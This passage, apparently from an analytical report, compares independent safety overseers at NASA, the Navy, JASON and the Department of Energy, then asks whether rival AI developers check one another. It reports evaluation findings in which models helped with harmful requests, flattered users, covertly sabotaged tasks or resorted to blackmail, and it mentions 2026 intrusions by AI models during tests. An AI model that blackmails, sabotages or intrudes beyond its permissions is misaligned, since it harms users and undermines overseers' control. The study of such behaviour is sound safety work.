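Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that the Pentagon had tired of JASON's bluntness, and said the group offered "the opposite of cheerleading". He had no direct evidence, and the office may just have given little thought to the other agencies. Some people also doubted that much would be lost. A former intelligence official told Defense News that they had come across only one JASON study in more than a decade, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality", but this is one anonymous opinion about one study. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, more usefully suggested that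 someone examine who had commissioned the studies and whether the results had helped.

On April 25, days before the money ran out, the NNSA offered to take over the contract temporarily. Its Administrator, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, had found JASON's work useful and wanted more studies. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that on May 3 members of Congress from both parties and both chambers wrote that losing the group could damage national security. In June the NNSA awarded MITRE $5 million for eight months and three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). The NNSA extended the contract for up to a year in January 2020, while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

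Having several sponsors saved JASON, as it had in 2002. An advisory group inside a single AI project might have only one possible sponsor, and nobody else would have a reason to rescue it.

### JASON's studies of artificial intelligence

JASON studied AI for the Pentagon in a January 2017 report. It thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, was a small part of the field and that warnings of a threat to humanity were poorly informed. It was more worried that neural networks were hard to verify, debug and protect from attack. In a second study that year, on health care, JASON found AI promising but wanted developers to test it rigorously before doctors relied on it.

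JASON's concern about verification has held up much better than its dismissal of general AI, which largely repeated what most computer scientists believed at the time. Its members did not work for AI companies, but that did not prevent them from sharing this belief.

### Who runs JASON now

MITRE still managed JASON in 2026. In March it began a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million, according to HigherGov (2026). The Pentagon's research and engineering office funded the order, although in 2019 Congress had expected the acquisition and sustainment office to take charge of JASON's contract.

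In May the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage JASON after MITRE's main contract expired on August 27. It planned to consider only university research centers and federally funded research centers, on the grounds that the work had to be unbiased. MITRE's order runs until the end of February 2027, though, so JASON should have a manager until then even if the Pentagon is slow to choose a successor.

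## How overseers come to share a program's assumptions

An overseer can start to think like the program it checks without anyone threatening or bribing it. Social scientists have variously attributed this to organizations absorbing their critics, industries obtaining the regulation they want, and everyone involved gradually getting used to a fault.

### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed his account of co-optation by studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) defines co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The TVA faced local opposition, so it let state agricultural colleges run much of its farm program. The colleges and their allies in the farm lobby then supported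 the agency. In return, the TVA's agricultural staff sided with better-off farmers, even against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

Selznick called this informal co-optation, because the TVA shared real power with a group strong enough to demand it. In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders a visible role but keeps the decisions to itself. An advisory panel is closer to the formal kind. NASA, for example, gains credibility from its safety panel but still decides when to launch.

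Selznick's main case is weak evidence that critics stop criticizing an agency once it appoints them, because the colleges changed the TVA at least as much as it changed them. His book inspired scholars to study organizations as places of political struggle between interest groups, according to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021). *Power Plays*, a reanalysis of the TVA's early years, emphasizes open conflict and "ruthless domination" more than Selznick did.

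### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Governments can coerce people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, suppress substitutes or fix prices. Voters might reject these favors if asked, but holding a vote on each one would cost far too much.

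In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He found this pattern, along with looser limits in states with more farm trucks and better roads. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The finding about railroads is more useful evidence for his theory than the finding about roads, because a government that cared only about the public would also let heavier trucks use better roads.

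Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says he "overclaims". According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of the theory, in which rules that protect the public on balance can still favor large companies. For example, a big manufacturer can afford to prove that a drug is safe much more easily than a small one can.

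Later work on shared culture is more relevant to embedded oversight bodies than Stigler's theory, which applies poorly because most of these bodies have no coercive power that an industry would want to acquire. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. This is hard to prove, because a regulator who agrees with bankers may just have found their arguments convincing.

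### Normalization of deviance and the O-rings

In Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident, reviewers can come to accept a program's risks even if nobody wants a friendly overseer. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle that NASA and its contractor Thiokol repeated for years. Engineers found a sign of danger in the booster joints and officially recorded it. They then reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and NASA launched again. At each review they compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, when they should have compared it with the original design.

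A standard can move a long way like this without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose reviewers will accept damage up to 20 percent deeper than the worst they have already accepted. After five flights that each reach the limit, they will accept damage about two and a half times as deep as they did at the start.

NASA's standard moved in the same direction, though its reviews followed no such formula. The original design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings. Early tests suggested a serious flaw in the joint, and some of NASA's engineers judged the design unacceptable, but neither Thiokol nor NASA accepted this, according to the Rogers Commission. After many more tests, the engineers responsible for the joint decided before the first flight, in 1981, that it was an acceptable risk, so the Shuttle could fly and any trouble called for a repair, not a redesign. *From Diana Vaughan's book*,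 a set of excerpts, recounts how the engineers took the condition of the joints after that flight as confirmation.

When hot gas first eroded an O-ring, the engineers ran tests and thought they understood the cause. The next launch went well, which seemed to prove them right. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says the engineers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Once erosion became common, they took its regularity as a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

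In January 1985, after the Shuttle had spent three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary ring behind it. This was strong evidence of danger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains that the engineers discounted it because the erosion was no deeper than they had seen before, the secondary ring was undamaged, and Florida was unlikely to be that cold again. They knew they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but getting it was a low priority.

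That spring, the primary ring in a nozzle joint failed and gas began to erode the secondary ring, according to AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2014). The engineers had been counting on secondary rings as backups, so this should have made them rethink their argument, but they blamed the leak-check procedure instead. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, regularly waived the launch constraint he had imposed. In the month before the accident, NASA closed the joint problem in its reporting system.

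Nearly all of this followed NASA's procedures. The reviews made the problem worse, because each signed acceptance became evidence for the next one. Vaughan told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that behavior outsiders see as deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

### Why reading the program's paperwork is not enough

Everyone at NASA who worked on the Shuttle knew about the O-ring erosion, but its overseers did not know how serious it was. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this "structural secrecy". Flight readiness reviews had four levels, and officials at each relied on analysis from the engineers below. NASA's safety offices could not run their own tests. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was more independent, as Vaughan had argued in 1990, but it inspected too rarely, and engineers did not bring it problems they had already classed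 as minor.

An overseer who trusts a program's categories could miss a serious problem. Until October 2002, NASA managers had classed every known loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a part of the shuttle's fuel tank, as an "in-flight anomaly". That month a large piece came off the ramp and damaged one of the boosters, but managers gave it a lower classification, "action". An overseer who counted anomalies would have missed the biggest foam strike up to that time, two flights before foam from the same part of the tank destroyed Columbia.

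An overseer could have read the files carefully and still missed how far the standard had moved. NASA used the term "in-family" for a problem that fell within its engineers' experience, and each acceptance came with a technical argument and signatures. A reader who compared the latest flight with the one before would have seen little or no change. To notice the overall shift, they would have had to go back to the original design requirement and redo the analysis. An overseer who didn't do this would inherit the program's new standard, however independent they were.

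### Did the managers know?

Many people think Vaughan was too kind to NASA's managers. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission thought the managers responsible for the boosters either knew or should have known how dangerous the joints were. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette.

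The best evidence for this view is what happened the evening before the launch. When Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in the cold, Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then talked privately with their engineers and voted to approve the launch without letting the engineers vote.

Vaughan replies that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives, according to a summary of her book by Psych Safety, a website on workplace safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made a similar point about Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, noting that a player knows they might die, while NASA's managers thought they had a maintenance problem. Vaughan also points out that NASA always stopped flying to fix faults that could clearly destroy the Shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. She does not deny the schedule pressure,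 but in her account it mattered mainly because it left no time or money to investigate faults that seemed minor.

The Columbia board's agreement with Vaughan adds less support than it seems to, because she wrote most of that chapter of the board's report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years of flight reviews but less so for that last evening, when engineers explicitly recommended a delay. Mulloy may have sincerely believed the earlier risk assessments and also found them convenient. It is hard to separate these motives using the record of what he said.

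Her theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. The Shuttle had anomalies on every flight, and most of them never hurt anyone. An overseer cannot judge whether a fault is dangerous just from knowing that engineers have got used to it.

This disagreement matters in practice because an overseer most needs private conversations with engineers if managers are concealing a danger, but its own data and analysis if they sincerely believe that the system is safe.

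### Which process fits each body

An oversight body can also fail while keeping its own opinions. This can happen through exclusion, when it loses access to the information or people it needs, or through disregard, when the program receives its advice but does not act on it.

Disregard fits the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel best. The panel objected to calling the Shuttle "operational" and later "mature", and NASA kept operating as if those words were accurate. The evidence for this is strong, because the panel published its warnings and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined how NASA responded. Normalization could explain why the panel missed the danger from the O-rings and foam, but its members may never have looked closely at either. The evidence for co-optation is weaker, since the whole panel resigned in frustration in 2003.

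The engineers at NASA's IV&V facility read the software themselves, so they are less likely than the panel to adopt a developer's conclusions. The facility's clearest problem has been a mild form of exclusion. The inspector general found in 2003 that the facility did not know about some projects, and in 2014 that it could not afford to check others. Those audits are good evidence about access and funding, but they did not test whether the engineers share the developers' assumptions.

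Exclusion clearly describes what happened to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, especially during the access denials of 2026. The evidence is strong because the department instructed staff in a memorandum to withhold information. The Board kept objecting, so co-optation is a poor explanation. Stigler's theory may partly explain why the department restricted access in 2018, a year after some contractors had asked it to reconsider its manual for dealing with the Board. But the contractors wanted less oversight, which is different from acquiring an overseer that works for them.

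JASON is the most likely case of co-optation, though the evidence is weak. Some members may have become attached to the sensor barrier they had proposed, and in its 2019 letter on plutonium, JASON accepted the NNSA's premise that the country needed to make new pits. However, JASON had refused to let DARPA choose its members, and its 2006 finding on how long pits last undermined the NNSA's case for making more. The Pentagon also let JASON's contract expire in 2019, which was closer to exclusion than to co-optation.

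### Remedies and what they cost

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal and limit how long they have to get comfortable with a program. They also force people out just as they become most useful. If a panel has staggered six-year terms and nobody serves twice, its members will average about three years on the panel, compared with 12 for the members who left NASA's panel in 2001.

Regular rotation brings in people who can still see that something is odd, but the effect may not last. Vaughan found that newcomers who object to a practice may go along with it once they hear the reasoning and learn that "this is the way we do it here". An easy precaution would be to ask new members, before the program briefs them, to write down whatever puzzles them. Rotation loses more knowledge when inspectors work at a site every day, because much of what they know applies only to that site.

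Bans on former employees are easy to enforce but can exclude the people who know most. In 2001, NASA appointed Shuttle veterans to its safety panel. A ban would have excluded them, but not an outsider who had trained with NASA's engineers and thought as they did. A waiting period, or a limit on how many seats former employees can fill, would lose less expertise. A ban would exclude even more expertise if there were only one AI project, because that project would have employed most of the people who had recently built a frontier model.

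Separate data collection is the most promising remedy because it makes an overseer less dependent on the program's paperwork. After Columbia, the accident board recommended an engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA had already begun setting up its Engineering and Safety Center, which planned to recheck recurring anomalies that engineers had dismissed as harmless. Vaughan doubted whether the center would have enough influence to overturn judgments that NASA had accepted for years. The center also needed skilled engineers, whom NASA's programs wanted too.

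A cheaper version would give an overseer the raw measurements from every flight before anyone categorizes them. With those measurements, a few analysts could have plotted the O-ring damage, which Marshall's safety office never did. But this works only for data the program already collects. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA had never tested what happens when foam from the bipod ramp hits the front edge of a wing. An overseer who wanted to know would have needed the money and authority to order the test.

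## When programs acted on the advice

None of the four bodies can halt work. They differ widely on the other six measures of independence, as they stood in late 2026:

| Measure | ASAP | IV&V program | The Board | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | NASA's Administrator | NASA | The President, with Senate approval | JASON's own members |
| Who pays | NASA | NASA, mostly from a central safety account | Congress | Agencies that want studies, through a Pentagon contract |
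| Access | No legal right | Good on the projects NASA selects | Strong legal right, much weaker in practice | Whatever each sponsor provides |
| Agenda | The panel, but NASA approves each meeting's agenda | NASA picks the projects | The Board | Mostly the sponsors |
| Publication | Yearly report to NASA and Congress | Findings go to the project | Publishes recommendations and site reports | The sponsor decides |
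| Duty to reply | None | An issue stays open until the project resolves it | The Secretary of Energy must reply in writing by a legal deadline | None |
| Power to halt work | None | None | None | None |

Independence was not enough to make programs act on advice. The Board has the strongest legal position, but programs did not follow its advice the most reliably. By 2026 it had one member, and the Department of Energy was withholding documents from it. The engineers in Fairmont belong to the agency they check, but they may prompt more changes than the other bodies because each issue they log needs an answer.

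The better-documented advice had these results:

| What the program did | ASAP | IV&V program | The Board | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it | Shuttle brakes; Starliner mission roles; Artemis III | Software issues that projects fixed (number unknown) | Gas monitors at Hanford | Lifetime of plutonium pits, 2006 |
| Acted on it late | Shortage of skilled Shuttle staff | No clear case | Earthquake safety at Los Alamos; safety culture at Hanford | No clear case |
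| Accepted it but did not carry it out | Shuttle engine pumps; most Shuttle upgrades | No clear case | New nuclear safety order, unissued in July 2026 | No clear case |
| Rejected it | Four-wheel landing gear | No clear case | Tritium buildings at Savannah River | No clear case |
| Cut the body's access, money or contract | No, but NASA replaced most members in 2001 | NASA proposed a 68 percent cut in 2025; Congress refused | Department restricted access in 2018 and 2026 | Sponsors ended support in 2002 and 2019 |

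The cuts were not necessarily retaliation, and some of the successes, such as Artemis III, may owe little to the advice.

### What went with uptake

Five circumstances were often present when programs acted on the advice. Nobody can say how much each one mattered, because there are so few cases and several of the circumstances usually occurred together.

The best-supported pattern is that programs acted more readily on specific faults than on general worries. NASA changed the Shuttle's brakes but kept operating as if the vehicle were "mature". In one exception, NASA agreed with ASAP that the Shuttle's hydraulic lines ran too close together but left them where they were. Part of the pattern may arise because it is much easier to check whether a brake has changed than whether an agency has become less complacent.

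There is good evidence that requiring a program to reply publicly to advice gets an answer, but only weak evidence that it leads the program to change. Secretaries of Energy usually accepted the Board's recommendations but could take years to carry them out. NASA, which had no such duty, also agreed in writing with some findings but did little about them.

Whether the department replies may also depend on how seriously it takes the Board. In 2025 the Board's officials told GAO that the department might pay less attention to their technical letters if seats stayed empty. The refusals in 2026 seem to confirm this. However, the department first restricted the Board's access in 2018, before the Board had ever lost its quorum.

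There is good evidence that allies in Congress help an oversight body survive. They helped rescue JASON in 2019, strengthened the Board's statute the same year and protected the IV&V program's funding in 2026. The evidence that they get advice carried out is weaker. The best examples are the laws on Rocky Flats and the new Los Alamos laboratory, which delayed work or funding until the Board was satisfied. Congress can also be an obstacle, as when it trimmed the Shuttle's budget.

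Accidents clearly lead governments to create overseers and reorganize agencies, but the evidence that these changes last is weak. NASA set up a headquarters safety office in July 1986, a month after the Rogers Commission reported. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA did not give the office the direct authority the commission had recommended. In 1990 the General Accounting Office found that safety offices at NASA's centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It suggested central funding, which would have taken power from program managers, but NASA had not introduced it by 2003.

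Programs may have acted on advice because it barely delayed their schedules, but the evidence for this is weak. When Isaacman turned Artemis III into a test flight, he kept 2028 as the date for a Moon landing, so following the panel's advice caused little delay. He was much less receptive when it questioned Artemis IV, which is now scheduled for that date, but his personal stake in the new plan could explain the difference just as well. Programs also don't always follow advice that would cause little delay. For example, NASA at first only partly followed ASAP's request to document why some projects went without IV&V.

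### Why the record overstates failure

People investigate disasters much more thoroughly than safe years. After Columbia broke up, investigators went through every report ASAP had written. Nobody searches a panel's reports as carefully for accidents it may have prevented, and such a search would be difficult because an accident that didn't happen leaves no physical evidence.

Suppose an overseer issues 100 warnings, of which 20 concern real dangers and 80 are false alarms. The program fixes 15 of the real dangers and ignores five, one of which causes a disaster. Investigators will find the ignored warning, and hardly anyone will remember the false alarms. The record therefore makes oversight look less useful than it was, because it leaves out the 15 fixes. Leaving out the false alarms also makes the overseer look more accurate than it was.

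Some warnings are never tested. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that ASAP had doubts about the Shuttle's filament-wound booster case, but the Challenger accident led the government to abandon the California launch site where NASA planned to use it. No one found out whether the case would have failed in flight.

Hindsight also affects how people judge reassurances. In November 1996 ASAP reviewed the single contract for Shuttle operations and concluded that streamlining had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". The accident board later wrote that the panel's passing grades "proved temporary", but it found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. The panel may therefore have been right in 1996, and few people would have looked at its review again if Columbia had landed safely.

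A smaller bias runs in the other direction. Many of the known successes come from sources with a reason to publicize them, such as NASA when it gives one of its engineers an award, or a campaign group that wants to protect the Board. The two biases are unlikely to cancel out.

A fairer study would start from the advice rather than the accidents. It could take every recommendation a body made in a given year, follow each one for a decade, and count the false alarms as well as the successes. The Board's formal recommendations suit this method best because the law requires a public reply to each. Near misses are also useful because they leave evidence that a prevented accident does not. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, tells its staff to take near misses and "pick them apart", and to look for related problems.

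### The Navy's power to refuse

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organizations whose safety engineers could do more than advise, including two in the Navy. SUBSAFE certifies that submarines can keep water out and return to the surface, and Naval Reactors is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion.

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing 129 people. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, salt spray shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints during its last shipyard stay and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the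 submarine's joints would have been substandard.

*U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018) reports that acoustic experts doubt there was a leak, because recordings of the sinking do not contain the noise it should have made. The Navy thoroughly reviewed submarine design, construction, training and operation rather than basing its reforms on one explanation.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices:

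- The program manager runs the submarine's construction or overhaul, including its cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions.
- The safety and quality office audits everyone's work.

Before a new submarine's sea trials, the program manager collects records of how workers designed, built and tested the parts that keep it watertight and able to surface. According to NAVSEA, the records for some materials go back to the quarry. The other two offices review and approve these records. A senior official then resolves any dissent, confirms that everyone agrees and decides whether to allow the trials. A second review follows the trials, before the submarine can operate without restrictions. The Navy will not certify a submarine if the records are missing, even if the workers did their jobs well.

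The people who want to sail therefore have to show that the submarine is safe, whereas Shuttle engineers who worried about foam had to show that it was dangerous. The Columbia board reported that the Shuttle program had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and that more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

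NASA knew about the alternatives before it lost Columbia. In 2002 an outside task force suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch. That August, NASA formed a team with the Navy to compare their safety practices, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). In December, a month before Columbia's last launch, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) listed the Navy's model for verifying compliance among possible changes.

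The example of Naval Reactors supports a separate overseer less clearly. Its director at the time, Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman, told Congress that safety did not belong to "a segregated safety department" (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*). His organization developed the reactors and also set and enforced their safety rules. Congress had distrusted much the same combination at the Department of Energy's weapons sites.

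The Columbia board emphasized that Naval Reactors kept technical decisions away from managers who had to worry about cost and schedule. This is compatible with Bowman's account, because engineers can be free of schedule pressure even if they designed the reactor. The director serves for eight years, long enough to outlast most officials who might want a faster schedule. A small group of analysts also checks that the rest of the staff are not "normalizing" threats to safety.

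By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the risk was constant, a rate above one accident per 1,800 reactor-years or so is unlikely. That is a very good record, but with the Navy's 103 reactors, even that rate would mean only about one accident every 18 years.

SUBSAFE's record is also impressive. According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan thought the program would not have prevented that loss, but it is hard to be sure because investigators never established the cause.

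The comparison probably exaggerates what SUBSAFE achieved, because losses had become rarer before it began. Cox lists only three submarines that sank in service from 1946 to 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven in the following 40 years, so losing one is still a clear improvement. But one of the three sank after battery explosions and another after a collision. Only Thresher had the kind of accident that SUBSAFE was mainly designed to prevent, and one loss is not enough to establish a rate.

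SUBSAFE may also have had a visible success in 2005, when the submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One man died and the bow was badly damaged, but the submarine could still surface.

In the Navy's SUBSAFE program, the power to refuse approval did not stop standards from slipping. Reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency", and people had begun to treat the program's requirements as goals. The Navy learned this because it had ordered an evaluation of the whole program and set up a separate office to audit it. The loss of Challenger made the reviews more urgent.

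The Columbia board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that independently verifies rockets for the Air Force. The board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this check failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The check may explain only part of this gap, because the two groups may also have had different rockets and budgets.

SUBSAFE's approach might not work for a technology that engineers do not yet understand. Submarine engineers can calculate the pressure at a given depth, test a joint and write down the standard it must meet. SUBSAFE also has a narrow purpose, and other Navy programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Even so, the Navy changed SUBSAFE's safety criteria 37 times in the program's first 11 years.

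Nobody can yet write comparable requirements for a frontier AI model, because researchers do not know what to measure inside a model to be confident that it will behave safely. An authority that could refuse approval would therefore have to block nearly everything or rely heavily on tests the developers had designed. A frontier model is more like the Shuttle, which the accident board considered still developmental, than like a submarine.

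Copying only the power to refuse could also disappoint. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors, told Congress in 1979 that "trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work". The senior managers who reported to Bowman averaged more than 25 years in the program, and no new AI project could hire people with that much experience with frontier models.

Some of the Navy's rules would still be useful because they require less knowledge of how the technology works. A project can forbid the person responsible for the schedule from granting safety exceptions. It can also require a decision on every recorded objection before work continues, and treat missing evidence as a reason to wait.

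## How competing AI developers check one another

A frontier AI developer can expose its rivals' errors, although it cannot halt their work as the Navy's safety offices can halt work on a submarine. It can test their models, repeat their safety results, solve the same problem in a different way, hire people who leave in protest, or report a fault that rivals then look for in their own models.

### The exchange of August 2025

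In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its tests through the other's API, the interface that lets outside programmers use a model, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so the tests could run.

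*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested both companies' models to see what they would try to do in difficult, invented situations. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, starting from 250 prompts. Claude also scored the results, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They judged that no model was "egregiously misaligned", but every model did something worrying. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and all of them, including o3, sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

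OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to talk out of their trained-in safeguards. The most useful comparison was on questions designed to provoke invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer these as often as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more up. The two companies had handled the same problem differently, and each could see the drawbacks of its own approach.

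The exchange seems to have mostly confirmed known problems. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though some of Anthropic's tests covered less familiar behavior, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. The overlap could mean that OpenAI already knew its models well, or that researchers at both companies look for and miss the same things.

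Anthropic's researchers also had much worse access than an embedded oversight body should have. They could not run tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out OpenAI's flagship o3-pro because it did not work with their tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in Anthropic's tool-use format in about 6 percent of conversations. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, but the researchers attributed most of the difference to their own test setup, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns.

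All the models were already public, so the exchange could not have stopped their release. OpenAI had also launched a successor, GPT-5, earlier in August. A rival that tests only finished products will usually find a fault after customers have started using the product.

Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organizing and each company knows its own models best. They thought publishing the tests would let more people use them. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to audit other models. Rivals can also lose access abruptly. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked access it had given OpenAI, in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. That article is a short news summary, so it is weak evidence for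 the details.

### Repeated results, departing staff and disclosures

The exchange also let one company check another's results. OpenAI had found in its own tests that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were the most robust. Most of Anthropic's tests supported this for o3. But o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models when Anthropic used a second automated tester that chose its own lines of questioning. With only its own tests, OpenAI would have had less reason to doubt its conclusion.

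Competition also lets dissenting staff move to another developer. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products, and joined Anthropic the same month. He could criticize his employer and keep working in his field, whereas a NASA engineer who lost an argument about the O-rings in 1985 had no other American shuttle program to join. The drawback is that the company loses an internal critic, whose knowledge of its newest models soon goes out of date.

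A disclosure by one developer can show others what to look for. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing without being told to. During the exchange, its researchers tested OpenAI's models for the same behavior and found it occasionally in all of them. They also ran scenarios built around Claude's known faults. In a modified version of one that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9 percent of samples and o4-mini in 1 percent. These faults were therefore not unique to Claude. But Anthropic ran the tests, so the example does not show that a disclosure leads a rival to search its own models.

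### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed unauthorized intrusions by AI models during tests. If one company's announcement led another to search its own records, that would be a valuable check, because no outsider could have searched those records. The order of the announcements is not enough to establish this, since a company might already have been investigating an intrusion of its own when a rival reported one. Establishing it would require knowing when and why each company began its search.

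The case for shared failure is stronger. Separate management and ownership did not prevent four developers from having the same kind of problem. More than one of the incidents involved the same outside testing firm. A mistake in such a firm's arrangements could affect all its customers, even if they compete with each other, but the firm could also pass on a warning from one customer to the others. These errors are correlated in the strict sense only if they had a common cause. The firm's arrangements may have been that cause, or the firm may just have been present for several of the intrusions.

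### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate teams can make the same mistake even without a common supplier. In the 1980s some engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams each write the same program, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

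Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

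Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than one test in 100. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests, eight failed.

To see how many shared failures independence would predict, suppose program i fails any given test with probability pᵢ. The chance that no program fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

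If P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance of a shared failure is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, and n tests should produce about nP of them. Knight and Leveson compared this with K, the number they observed:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A value above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99 percent confidence. The measured value was 100.51, which implies that independence would have produced only about 126 shared failures, a tenth of the actual number.

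The faults behind these failures were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers had not prevented shared faults. Experience had not prevented them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others.

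Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they claimed only that the method might be less reliable than its theory predicted, not that multiple versions were useless.

The experiment is a reason to doubt that separate AI companies are separate checks. The programmers made the same mistakes because parts of the task were hard and they had similar gaps in their knowledge. Two AI developers could overlook the same danger for the same reasons, even if they never hired each other's staff or bought from the same supplier.

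In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers instead of students, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of them failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The others averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average for a single program, so voting gave them no protection. A second or third checker may therefore catch almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether it has the same blind spot as the first.

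The two research teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weak spots in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had checked carefully and thought clear. If Ron and colleagues are right, competing developers may be more independent than these programs, because each company decides for itself what its models should do. However, the companies train their models on much of the same public text.

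### How often different models make the same mistake

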